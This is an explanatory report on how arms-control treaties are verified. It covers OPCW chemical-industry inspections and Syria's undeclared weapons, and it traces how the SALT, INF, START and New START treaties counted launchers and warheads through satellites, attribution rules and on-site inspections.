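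The purpose rule has a weakness too, because governments can lie about their intentions. The exception for law enforcement is especially easy to abuse, because police may use chemicals that soldiers may not use in war. A state could develop a powerful sedative, describe it as a police weapon and hold large amounts of it. Opioids are an obvious candidate, and the schedules list only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system, BZ. In 2021 the CWC's members decided that using such chemicals as aerosols for law enforcement was incompatible with the treaty. The decision removed one excuse, but it did not add opioids to a schedule, so companies that make them have no new duty to declare them as scheduled chemicals.

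The test of types and quantities helps because inspectors can apply it using stocks and records, so they depend less on judging intention. It works best where a lawful use needs a predictable amount, as with thiodiglycol in ink. It works poorly for chlorine, since a waterworks can lose a few cylinders without its consumption looking unusual, and for very potent agents, since a quantity small enough for research could still kill many people.

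## How declared chemical plants are inspected

OPCW inspectors have watched governments destroy chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and they visit ordinary chemical companies to check that nobody is making new weapons. The destruction work could end because a sarin rocket has no lawful use, so inspectors only had to confirm that it was gone. Industry inspections have no end point because the plants and most of their chemicals are lawful.

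### Destroying the declared stocks

A state had to declare its weapons and weapons plants within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. Inspectors checked the stocks against the declaration, sealed the stores and monitored the plants where the weapons were destroyed. States also had to close their weapons plants, then destroy them or, with the other members' approval, convert them to lawful uses. According to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), 14 states declared 97 of these plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23.

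Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, the last of which were destroyed in Kentucky in July 2023. One of the eight, widely understood to be South Korea, asked the OPCW not to name it. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a manual from India's National Authority for officials who escort inspectors, gives the deadline for destroying them as April 2007, with extensions of up to five years. The United States therefore finished 11 years after the latest date the convention allowed. The delay did little harm to verification because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were.

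The total leaves out old munitions, which people still find. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items that Japan had abandoned on Chinese territory, of which 118,620 had been destroyed.

### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a British ink company uses about 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Inspectors may visit the site because this exceeds the 10-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors. The company reports its figures to the UK National Authority, the government office responsible for the convention. That office sends the OPCW a declaration for the past year by the end of March and a forecast for the next year by early November.

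The OPCW depends on governments for this information, and some file late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that filed for 2024. Of these, 25 missed the deadline, including Kuwait, which filed a year late.

OPCW staff then choose which sites to visit. For Schedule 2 sites, they consider the risk from the chemical, the quantity and the plant itself. They choose Schedule 3 sites by a weighted random draw that accounts for the plant's characteristics and the need to spread inspections fairly among regions. They use the same method for "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted organic chemicals. States must declare any that make more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

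According to the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the ink company would get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. A Schedule 1 facility gets 24 hours, and Schedule 3 and other plants get 120. Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment and must get them to the site within 12 hours. Managers then brief the inspectors, who know little about the plant beforehand because companies do not have to declare their manufacturing processes.

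Inspectors may look at reactors, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. They also ask about air filters, gas detectors and the medicines in the first aid room. Workers making a nerve agent would need much better protection than workers making ink, so unusual safety equipment could be a clue that a plant is making weapons.

The company may protect its secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see but still lets them get their questions answered. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. They can also let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The company must still show that its work is lawful, and the British guide warns that routine use of managed access will arouse suspicion. Companies that run AI data centres would probably want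 similar protection for their secrets.

After the tour, inspectors check the records. At the ink company, they would try to account for the previous three years' thiodiglycol using invoices, delivery notes, production logs and stocktakes. If the company started one year with 2 tonnes, bought 12, used 11.5 in ink and lost 0.3 as waste, it should have 2.2 tonnes left. The method resembles a nuclear material balance, but inspectors rely much more on the company's paperwork.

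Inspectors seldom test a plant's chemicals. Six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling, and none did in 2021 or 2022. Site staff take any samples while the inspectors watch, and the analysis happens on site if there is a suitable laboratory.

A Schedule 2 inspection can last up to 96 hours, and a visit to a Schedule 3 or other plant up to 24. Inspectors then have 24 hours to write a preliminary report, which the company and the government can read and comment on. Small errors such as wrong addresses lead to a request for further information. A more serious mistake, such as leaving out a plant that the state should have declared, becomes an "issue requiring further attention". Inspectors record an "uncertainty" if they could not reconcile the records or did not get enough access to rule out Schedule 1 production.

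In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties and 11 issues requiring further attention, but recommended further information after 108 of the 200 inspections. Another three visits were to plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. Inspections therefore find many mistakes in declarations, though the British guide suggests that most are minor.

### What the checks leave out

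At Schedule 2 and 3 sites, inspectors check that the activity matches the declaration and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, especially signs that the site produced them. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that nobody has diverted the listed chemicals to weapons. According to India's manual, visits to other plants are usually site tours. None of these inspections accounts for all of a chemical in the country, as nuclear accounting tries to do for nuclear material. A company might show where its own 12 tonnes of a chemical went, but the inspectors would not follow every tonne it sold through later buyers.

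Trade figures show how far the OPCW is from a national balance. Members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Many of these probably have innocent causes, such as different rules for mixtures or a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January. But states reported moving about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year, and a 1% error in that total would be nearly 5,700 tonnes, more than four times the stock that Syria declared.

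Accounting for all of these chemicals would be expensive and might reveal little, because they are used up in making plastics, pesticides and other products. Full accounting also matters less than it would for plutonium, since chemical weapons take tonnes of material to have much military effect. But without it, inspectors could certify every site they visited and not notice that a state had bought precursors through a company below the thresholds.

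### How often inspectors come

The OPCW's figures for the end of 2024 make it possible to estimate how long an average site waits between visits.

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
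| All sites | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Inspectors visited about 3% of the other chemical production facilities in a year. If every plant had the same chance of being selected each year, nearly three-quarters would go ten years without a visit. Selection is weighted toward riskier plants, so they wait less time for an inspection and the others wait longer.

British figures are similar. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows 16 inspections of such plants from 2021 to 2025, when about 70 organisations a year declared them. That is about one inspection per organisation every 22 years.

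The gap between inspections is longer in countries with large chemical industries because the convention limits how many inspections a state receives. For Schedule 3 and other plants combined, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 plants can receive up to four inspections a year, or one per plant every five years. A country with 1,000 plants can receive up to 20, or one per plant every 50 years. The limit keeps inspections from becoming a heavy burden on large industries, but it also means that plants are checked least often in the countries with the most capacity.

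The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, and about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. The UK's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supports a return to 241. If all 41 visits this would add went to the other chemical production facilities, the average gap between inspections of each facility would still be about 25 years.

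A lack of money may prevent even that. Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's director-general in July 2026, said in November that members owed about €20 million, or a quarter of the budget. She asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

Routine visits alone would pose little risk to a government that wanted to misuse one of these plants. They are probably useful mainly because the possibility of inspection makes companies keep records and governments keep track of what their chemical industries are doing.

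### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under Article IX, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection that another member has requested. According to the British guide, the notice is 12 hours and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention.

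The accused state can still delay the inspection by disputing the boundary of the area to be inspected, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside. Inspectors can monitor the exits in the meantime. The state may use managed access to protect military secrets, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the British guide was written, and the OPCW recorded no requests in 2024. No government appears to have requested one between then and early December 2026, although the OPCW still trains for them.

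One possible explanation for the lack of requests is that the threat of inspection deters states from building secret weapons plants, since any of 192 other members could have inspectors sent within days. This is almost impossible to confirm, because a state that gave up the idea would leave no evidence. Another possible explanation is that requests are too politically risky. The requesting government must openly accuse another state and may have to reveal its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the site was emptied during the delay, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. It might also demand an inspection of the accuser's own defence laboratories.

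The record supports the second explanation. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison instead of requesting an inspection in Russia. In November 2026 it accused Russian forces of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, and asked Sudan to investigate similar allegations itself. These methods are less confrontational and suit cases where a weapon has already been used, but they are less useful for finding a hidden stockpile.

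### What Syria left out

Syria is the hardest case for the claim that challenge inspections deter cheating. President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC in 2013 to avoid American air strikes and declared chemical weapons activity at 26 locations. The work was a success as measured by what Syria declared and handed over, since inspectors verified that all 27 declared production plants were destroyed and other countries destroyed the chemicals.

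OPCW staff soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 they raised 26 issues with Syria and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. Under their questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities, work on six more agents and a substantial number of munitions. In 2018 inspectors found traces of a Schedule 2 chemical in samples from a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus, and six years later Syria still had not explained them to the inspectors' satisfaction. The inspectors could tell that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find what was missing while the government was hiding it.

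Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) mentions more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By late May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. They had found chemical warfare agents in buried barrels and concluded that Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army was investigating.

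In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Syria*. At the Security Council, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. That is a fair question about who made and used the weapons, but it does not explain why the declaration omitted them.

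Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. Dallafior called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. She added that in early November a team had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

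## Why the first strategic arms treaties counted launchers

Nuclear and chemical inspectors visit sites that governments have declared. American and Soviet negotiators could not rely on such visits when they began the SALT negotiations in 1969. The Soviet government rejected inspections for fear of espionage, according to Baker, so an agreement could limit only what each side could observe from outside the other's territory.

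Launchers were well suited to counting by satellite. Crews need many months to dig and fit out a silo, which is a reinforced shaft with a heavy door. Shipyards take years to build a missile submarine, and the hatches over its launch tubes are visible on the deck. Analysts can count silos and launch tubes in satellite photographs repeated every few weeks, but they cannot count missiles inside a shed.

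### The 1972 freeze

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. Its text (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972) barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under construction. Either side could add submarine tubes beyond a set number only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers.

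The figures below come from the letter in which the Department of State (1972) submitted the agreements to Nixon.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes before any replacement | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement gives no number for land-based launchers, and the Soviet figure is an American estimate. Satellite photographs therefore provided the count that the parties declare in other treaties.

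In Article V, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which included its satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The promise did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to. The American delegation said it was important that the article apply to submarines being fitted out or berthed.

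Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union defined national technical means. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States did not want to discuss its more sensitive methods with the Soviets and feared that an incomplete list might leave some methods unprotected. SIPRI thought the vagueness virtually guaranteed misunderstanding.

### What the freeze left out

The agreement did not limit how many missiles a country could build or store, but a missile without a launcher cannot be fired. When President Reagan proposed new cuts, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that if the two sides cut missiles but left the empty silos and tubes standing, either could secretly refill them. The agreement also did not stop crews from reloading a silo after a launch, although in a nuclear war the silo might not survive long enough.

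The freeze also did not cover launchers on trucks or trains. The United States wanted to ban them, but withdrew the proposal in May 1972 to finish the agreement. It announced instead that it would consider any deployment of them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, though this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

The agreement's most important omission was the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which could each strike a different target, in 1970. The State Department told Nixon that the agreement did not prohibit converting silos for the new Minuteman III missile or submarine tubes for the Poseidon missile.

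The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that the Minuteman force would grow from about 1,100 re-entry vehicles to about 2,100 with no new silos. The 2,100 figure matches a force of 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 450 older missiles with one. The increase was larger at sea, where the US Navy fitted Poseidon missiles to 31 submarines with 16 tubes each. At about ten warheads a missile, these submarines carried nearly 5,000. By the late 1970s, the 1,710 American launchers could therefore send warheads to more than 7,000 separate targets.

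The Soviet Union followed a few years later. It had about 300 silos for heavy missiles, most built for the SS-9, which usually carried one very large warhead. The SS-9's replacement, the SS-18, could carry ten, so by the 1980s the Soviet Union's 308 heavy silos could hold missiles with 3,080 warheads.

The freeze did not cause this growth. The American programme began before the agreement, and according to the briefing notes the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so the freeze hardly constrained it. One purpose of MIRV was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty made this less necessary by limiting each side to 200 deployed interceptors, but MIRV deployments continued.

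The negotiators could also have banned multiple warheads. In the ABM Treaty, signed on the same day and checked by the same means, they agreed not to develop, test or deploy interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead, or systems for rapidly reloading interceptor launchers. Banning a weapon is easier when neither side has deployed it, and in 1972 the United States was well ahead in multiple warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, was the first agreement to limit the number of missiles that carried them.

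### Defining a launcher and getting rid of one

Even a simple freeze requires several definitions. The two sides defined an intercontinental missile as one whose range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. They also agreed not to convert other silos to hold modern heavy missiles, but could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the Soviet SS-11, the largest existing light missile.

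Both sides agreed that modernised silos would grow by no more than 10–15% in their dimensions, but a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more volume. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, a much larger missile than the SS-11, into rebuilt SS-11 silos. American critics protested, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile.

Satellites could also detect a silo without showing what it was for. After the freeze began, American analysts noticed new silos at Soviet missile fields, which Moscow said were launch control centres. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists them among the alleged Soviet breaches, but American officials eventually accepted the Soviet explanation.

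The two governments then had to agree on when a launcher stopped counting. In 1974 their Standing Consultative Commission, a forum for settling such questions, drew up rules for scrapping the launchers that new submarines replaced. The rules required that satellites be able to detect any attempt to bring a scrapped launcher back into use, and that restoring one not be substantially quicker than building a new one. The commission's minutes are in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974).

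Crews had to remove a silo's launch equipment, dismantle or destroy its door and upper works, and leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. Shipyards had to dismantle submarines in the open, keeping the hatches open throughout. They could scrap the whole vessel or cut out the section that held the missile tubes. Each side reported its progress twice a year, a modest start towards declarations.

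START made the rules for eliminating silos stricter in 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, crews had to dig out a silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. The hole then had to stay visible for 90 days. Until the digging or blasting was done, the silo counted as if it still held a missile, so the owner gained nothing by delaying.

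Mobile launchers needed another approach because they can leave before the next satellite passes, as Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service describes in a chapter of Podvig's *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022). Sensors fixed to every missile would have made counting easy, but the other side could also have used them to target the missiles in a war. START instead confined mobile missiles to designated areas, with exceptions for purposes such as exercises, and limited the number of structures there that could house them. It also limited each side to 250 spare mobile missiles and 110 spare launchers, so that neither could quickly assemble a second force from storage.

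These rules had a large exception. Baker notes that in a crisis, either side could disperse its forces and suspend almost all the checks. Mobile missiles are useful mainly because an enemy cannot find them, and neither government would give that up for verification.

### The INF Treaty and the factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Both sides had to destroy the missiles, the launchers and much of their supporting equipment. By 1 June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

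Both sides kept the nuclear warheads, which they could remove along with the guidance equipment before destroying a missile. The United States rebuilt the warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs for aircraft. The treaty therefore removed a fast means of attack from Europe without requiring either side to destroy any nuclear explosives.

A total ban was easier to check than a limit. After the three years allowed for destruction, any banned missile found was a violation, so inspectors did not have to work out whether it was within a quota or carried a nuclear warhead. But they still had to know how many missiles existed at the start, and that required the access Moscow had refused in 1972. By July 1987 the Soviet government had agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021).

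Each side listed its missiles and the sites that held them. Inspectors then visited those sites to count and measure the missiles, and watched crews destroy them. They could return with less than 24 hours' notice during the three years of destruction and for ten years afterwards. They had no right to visit unlisted sites.

The closest inspections were at two missile plants. From July 1988, American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still legally made the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's.

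A fence surrounded each plant, and any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by one gate. Inspectors measured these vehicles and could use sensors to image their contents. Eight times a year they could also open one without warning, so a manager who wanted to ship a banned missile could not know which vehicle they would choose.

Gate monitoring could not reveal production at another factory. But Woolf argues that a secret missile force would also have needed hidden bases, repair shops and crews, and would have had to do without flight tests, which the treaty banned and radar could detect. This made cheating harder, though not impossible. Under START, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk, but now to count lawful mobile missiles as they left. New START dropped the arrangement, reportedly because it cost a lot and revealed little.

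The INF Treaty failed over a missile whose range inspectors could not determine from its exterior. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, and Russia denied that its missile violated the treaty. Podvig argues that the dispute could have been resolved if the treaty had included a way to verify a cruise missile's range. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

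### Were launchers chosen because they were visible?

The order in which the two countries regulated launchers and missiles suggests that visibility mattered a great deal. When they could verify limits only by satellite, they limited silos and submarine tubes. Once inspectors could visit bases and stand at factory gates, the treaties also covered mobile launchers and stored missiles. START's elimination rules follow the same logic. A country giving up a silo had to move the missile at least 1,000 metres away and destroy the silo, while a country giving up a mobile missile had to destroy the missile itself as inspectors watched.

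The 1972 freeze left out some weapons that could be observed, largely because at least one side wanted to keep them. Satellites could see bombers on runways, but the agreement did not mention bombers. An encyclopedia entry, *SALT Treaties*, notes that the United States had a significant advantage in bombers and in nuclear weapons based close to the Soviet Union. Radar could observe flight tests of missiles with multiple warheads, which the agreement also left alone.

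The rival argument is that the treaties counted launchers because, in a surprise attack, the number of missiles a country can fire at once matters more than the number in its warehouses. Some of the 1972 terms fit this argument. The freeze on heavy launchers applied to the Soviet missiles that most worried American planners. The replacement rules let each side trade old land-based launchers for submarine tubes, which are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but not the other way round.

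The argument fails when warheads are counted. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. The Soviet Union would then have needed 2,108 warheads to destroy the 1,054 American silos. In 1972, its 1,618 land-based missiles could not have delivered that many with one warhead each. A decade later, its 308 heavy missiles alone could have carried enough, although it had built no more silos for them.

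American negotiators seem to have known that the freeze did not solve this problem. On 9 May 1972, before the signing, their delegation said later talks should aim to reduce threats to the survival of each side's retaliatory forces. It added that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

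## How warheads were counted through missiles and bombers

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit warheads as well as launchers, but neither would let the other look inside a missile's nose. Each could still follow the other's flight tests, using radars, ships and aircraft near the test ranges to track the re-entry vehicles as they fell. Negotiators used these tests to agree on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every missile of that type was counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. This method is called attribution, and a rule that sets the number is called a counting rule.

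SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, used an early form of attribution. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one. The treaty would have capped launchers and bombers at 2,250, of which at most 1,320 could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The two sides also agreed not to put more warheads on a missile type than they had already tested on it, but they did not count total warheads. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, though both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

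### START's warhead total

START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*) did limit total warheads. In an accompanying memorandum, the two sides listed how many warheads would be counted for each existing missile type, such as three for the American Minuteman III, ten for the Soviet SS-18 and one for the mobile SS-25. A launcher counted as loaded even when its missile was away for repair.

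The limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads applied seven years after the treaty took effect. The treaty set interim limits of 2,100 missiles and bombers and 9,150 attributed warheads after three years, and 1,900 and 7,950 after five. No more than 4,900 of the final 6,000 warheads could be attributed to ballistic missiles, so a side could reach the full total only if at least 1,100 were attributed to bombers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, dates full implementation to 2001.

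A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested on it. Empty release movements counted too, so a missile that dropped six re-entry vehicles and went through the motions of dropping four more counted as having ten. For large new missiles tested with one small warhead, the minimum count was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (the load it can deliver) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down. A missile that could deliver 1,000 kg and had flown with a single 130 kg re-entry vehicle would have counted as carrying at least three.

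Neither side could load a missile with more warheads than the number assigned to its type, and inspectors could look at the front of a chosen missile to check. If a country loaded fewer, the missile counted as carrying fewer only under strict conditions. The country could lower the numbers for a few existing types, by at most 1,250 warheads in total, and could not keep land-based missiles of one type with different numbers at the same base. If it removed more than two warheads from each missile, or even one from each Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. This was presumably meant to stop the country from putting the warheads straight back.

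The rules for bombers were more generous. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Each additional bomber of this kind counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. The usual justification is that a treaty meant to prevent a surprise attack could reasonably favour bombers over missiles, because bombers take hours to reach their targets.

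### One force under two treaties

START attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile. New START, signed in 2010, counted the re-entry vehicles mounted on each missile, and one warhead per bomber. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type to which START attributes three warheads, but loads only one on each, and has 50 bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear cruise missiles. START would count 300 warheads on the missiles, and New START would count 100. New START would also count 50 warheads for the bombers, although they could carry 800.

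| Method | 100 missiles | 50 bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, American force | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| START, Soviet force | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| New START | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Weapons carried with the bombers loaded | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Weapons carried with the bombers empty | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Most the force could carry | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |

START's total for the American force is close to 900 only because two errors partly cancel out. It overstates the missile warheads by 200 and understates the weapons on loaded bombers by 300. New START counts the missile warheads exactly but leaves out 750 of the 800 weapons on the loaded bombers.

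The treaty's total is much closer to the actual number of warheads if the bombers are empty, as both countries normally kept them. The Arms Control Association explains that inspectors visiting a bomber base would have found no weapons on the aircraft to count, so the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure of one warhead per bomber.

The better method depends on which danger worries a government more. New START's count shows how many warheads an enemy's missiles could deliver today. START's count is closer to how many they could deliver after crews had filled the empty places, so it gives less warning of a sudden change in loading but leaves less room for one. (A limit on AI computing would involve a similar choice, between what chips could compute and what they have computed.)

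### New START's limits

The 2002 Moscow Treaty, signed between these two treaties, committed each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia wanted definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like START's but did not get them. Each government therefore counted in its own way, and Russia left out bomber weapons in storage.

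New START restored common rules. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set three limits, which applied from February 2018:

- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles or counted for deployed bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping hundreds of empty silos to fill in a crisis. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but each side had to keep them away from launch sites and report their locations. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) notes that missiles, bombers and their warheads continued to count until their owner converted or eliminated the delivery vehicles by the agreed procedures.

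A re-entry vehicle counted as one warhead even if it carried a conventional explosive. Inspectors therefore did not have to establish that it was nuclear, and neither side could exempt a missile by describing its load as conventional.

The Arms Control Association calculates that New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is 74% below START's 6,000 and about 30% below the Moscow Treaty's upper figure of 2,200. The first comparison is misleading because the two treaties counted differently, as the example shows. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, written when the treaty was new, also questioned the second, because a country already at 1,700 would have to remove only 150 warheads, less than 9%, and the bomber rule might allow it to avoid removing any. This criticism is sound if the aim was to reduce the number of weapons a country could use, but it matters less if the aim was to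 limit the fast weapons ready to fire, since bombers without weapons on board cannot take part in a surprise attack.

### How the checks fitted together

Twice a year, the two sides exchanged updated figures for New START's shared database. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving the factory, moving to another base or being sent for destruction. These notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed message offices in Washington and Moscow.

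Every missile and bomber also had its own code, called a unique identifier. Without these codes, a host could have shown inspectors the same missile at two bases and hidden another. If inspectors found a missile that was missing from the database, or that the database placed elsewhere, they had evidence of a mistake or a violation. Identifiers could not help inspectors detect a missile they never saw.

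Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. These included a count of the covered re-entry vehicles on one chosen missile. The hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, so the inspectors could compare their count with the declared figure.

Inspectors chose one missile per visit, and the hosts did not know in advance which it would be. Suppose a country had secretly added a warhead to one missile in ten. Each random choice would have a 10% chance of finding an extra warhead. The chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten visits in a year, and 96% after three years at that rate. With 500 missiles, the country would have gained 50 warheads, about 3% of the limit. If it had overloaded half its missiles, ten visits would almost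 certainly have exposed it. The real odds were somewhat lower because some visits went to bomber bases and inspectors could not board submarines at sea.

The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered spare missiles and launchers, confirmed conversions and eliminations, and checked that sites removed from the list had not returned to use. Neither type gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. Each side relied on its satellites to find those, so both sides' promise not to conceal their forces mattered. The promise still allowed existing shelters and the usual covering of equipment at missile bases.

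According to the State Department, the two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020, and had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The inspections used nearly the full quota of 36 a year. Both countries announced they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and the State Department's annual reports found Russia in compliance until a dispute over inspections in 2022. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and the United States reported 1,420.

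### The dispute over converted launchers

Russia's main complaint was about launchers that the United States no longer counted. To get down to the limit of 800, the US Navy disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, and the Air Force converted 41 B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use. The United States also reclassified four silos as training launchers. Russia said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons, rejected the new category for the silos, and claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit. The United States answered that it had followed the treaty's procedures.

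The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* supports one part of Russia's complaint, that the conversions could be undone. It reports that the United States could reopen the submarine tubes and that a law passed in July 2025 provided $62 million for such work after 1 March 2026. The work would probably take several months, if not years, and would face significant opposition inside the government. The fact that the tubes could be reopened therefore did not mean they were ready for use while the treaty was in force.

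### From suspension to expiry

Inspections never restarted after the pandemic. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. That August, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions stopped Russian teams from making equivalent inspections. In November it postponed a meeting of the commission that was supposed to settle such disputes.

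President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty let either side withdraw with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. As conditions for returning, Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future talks cover British and French weapons. Russia stopped sharing data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test), though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own information.

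When the treaty was working, Russia declared an exact number of warheads and inspectors checked it missile by missile. Afterwards, American officials could still estimate the number from satellites and other intelligence, but less precisely. The State Department concluded in its reports that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the limits. For 2024, it also concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

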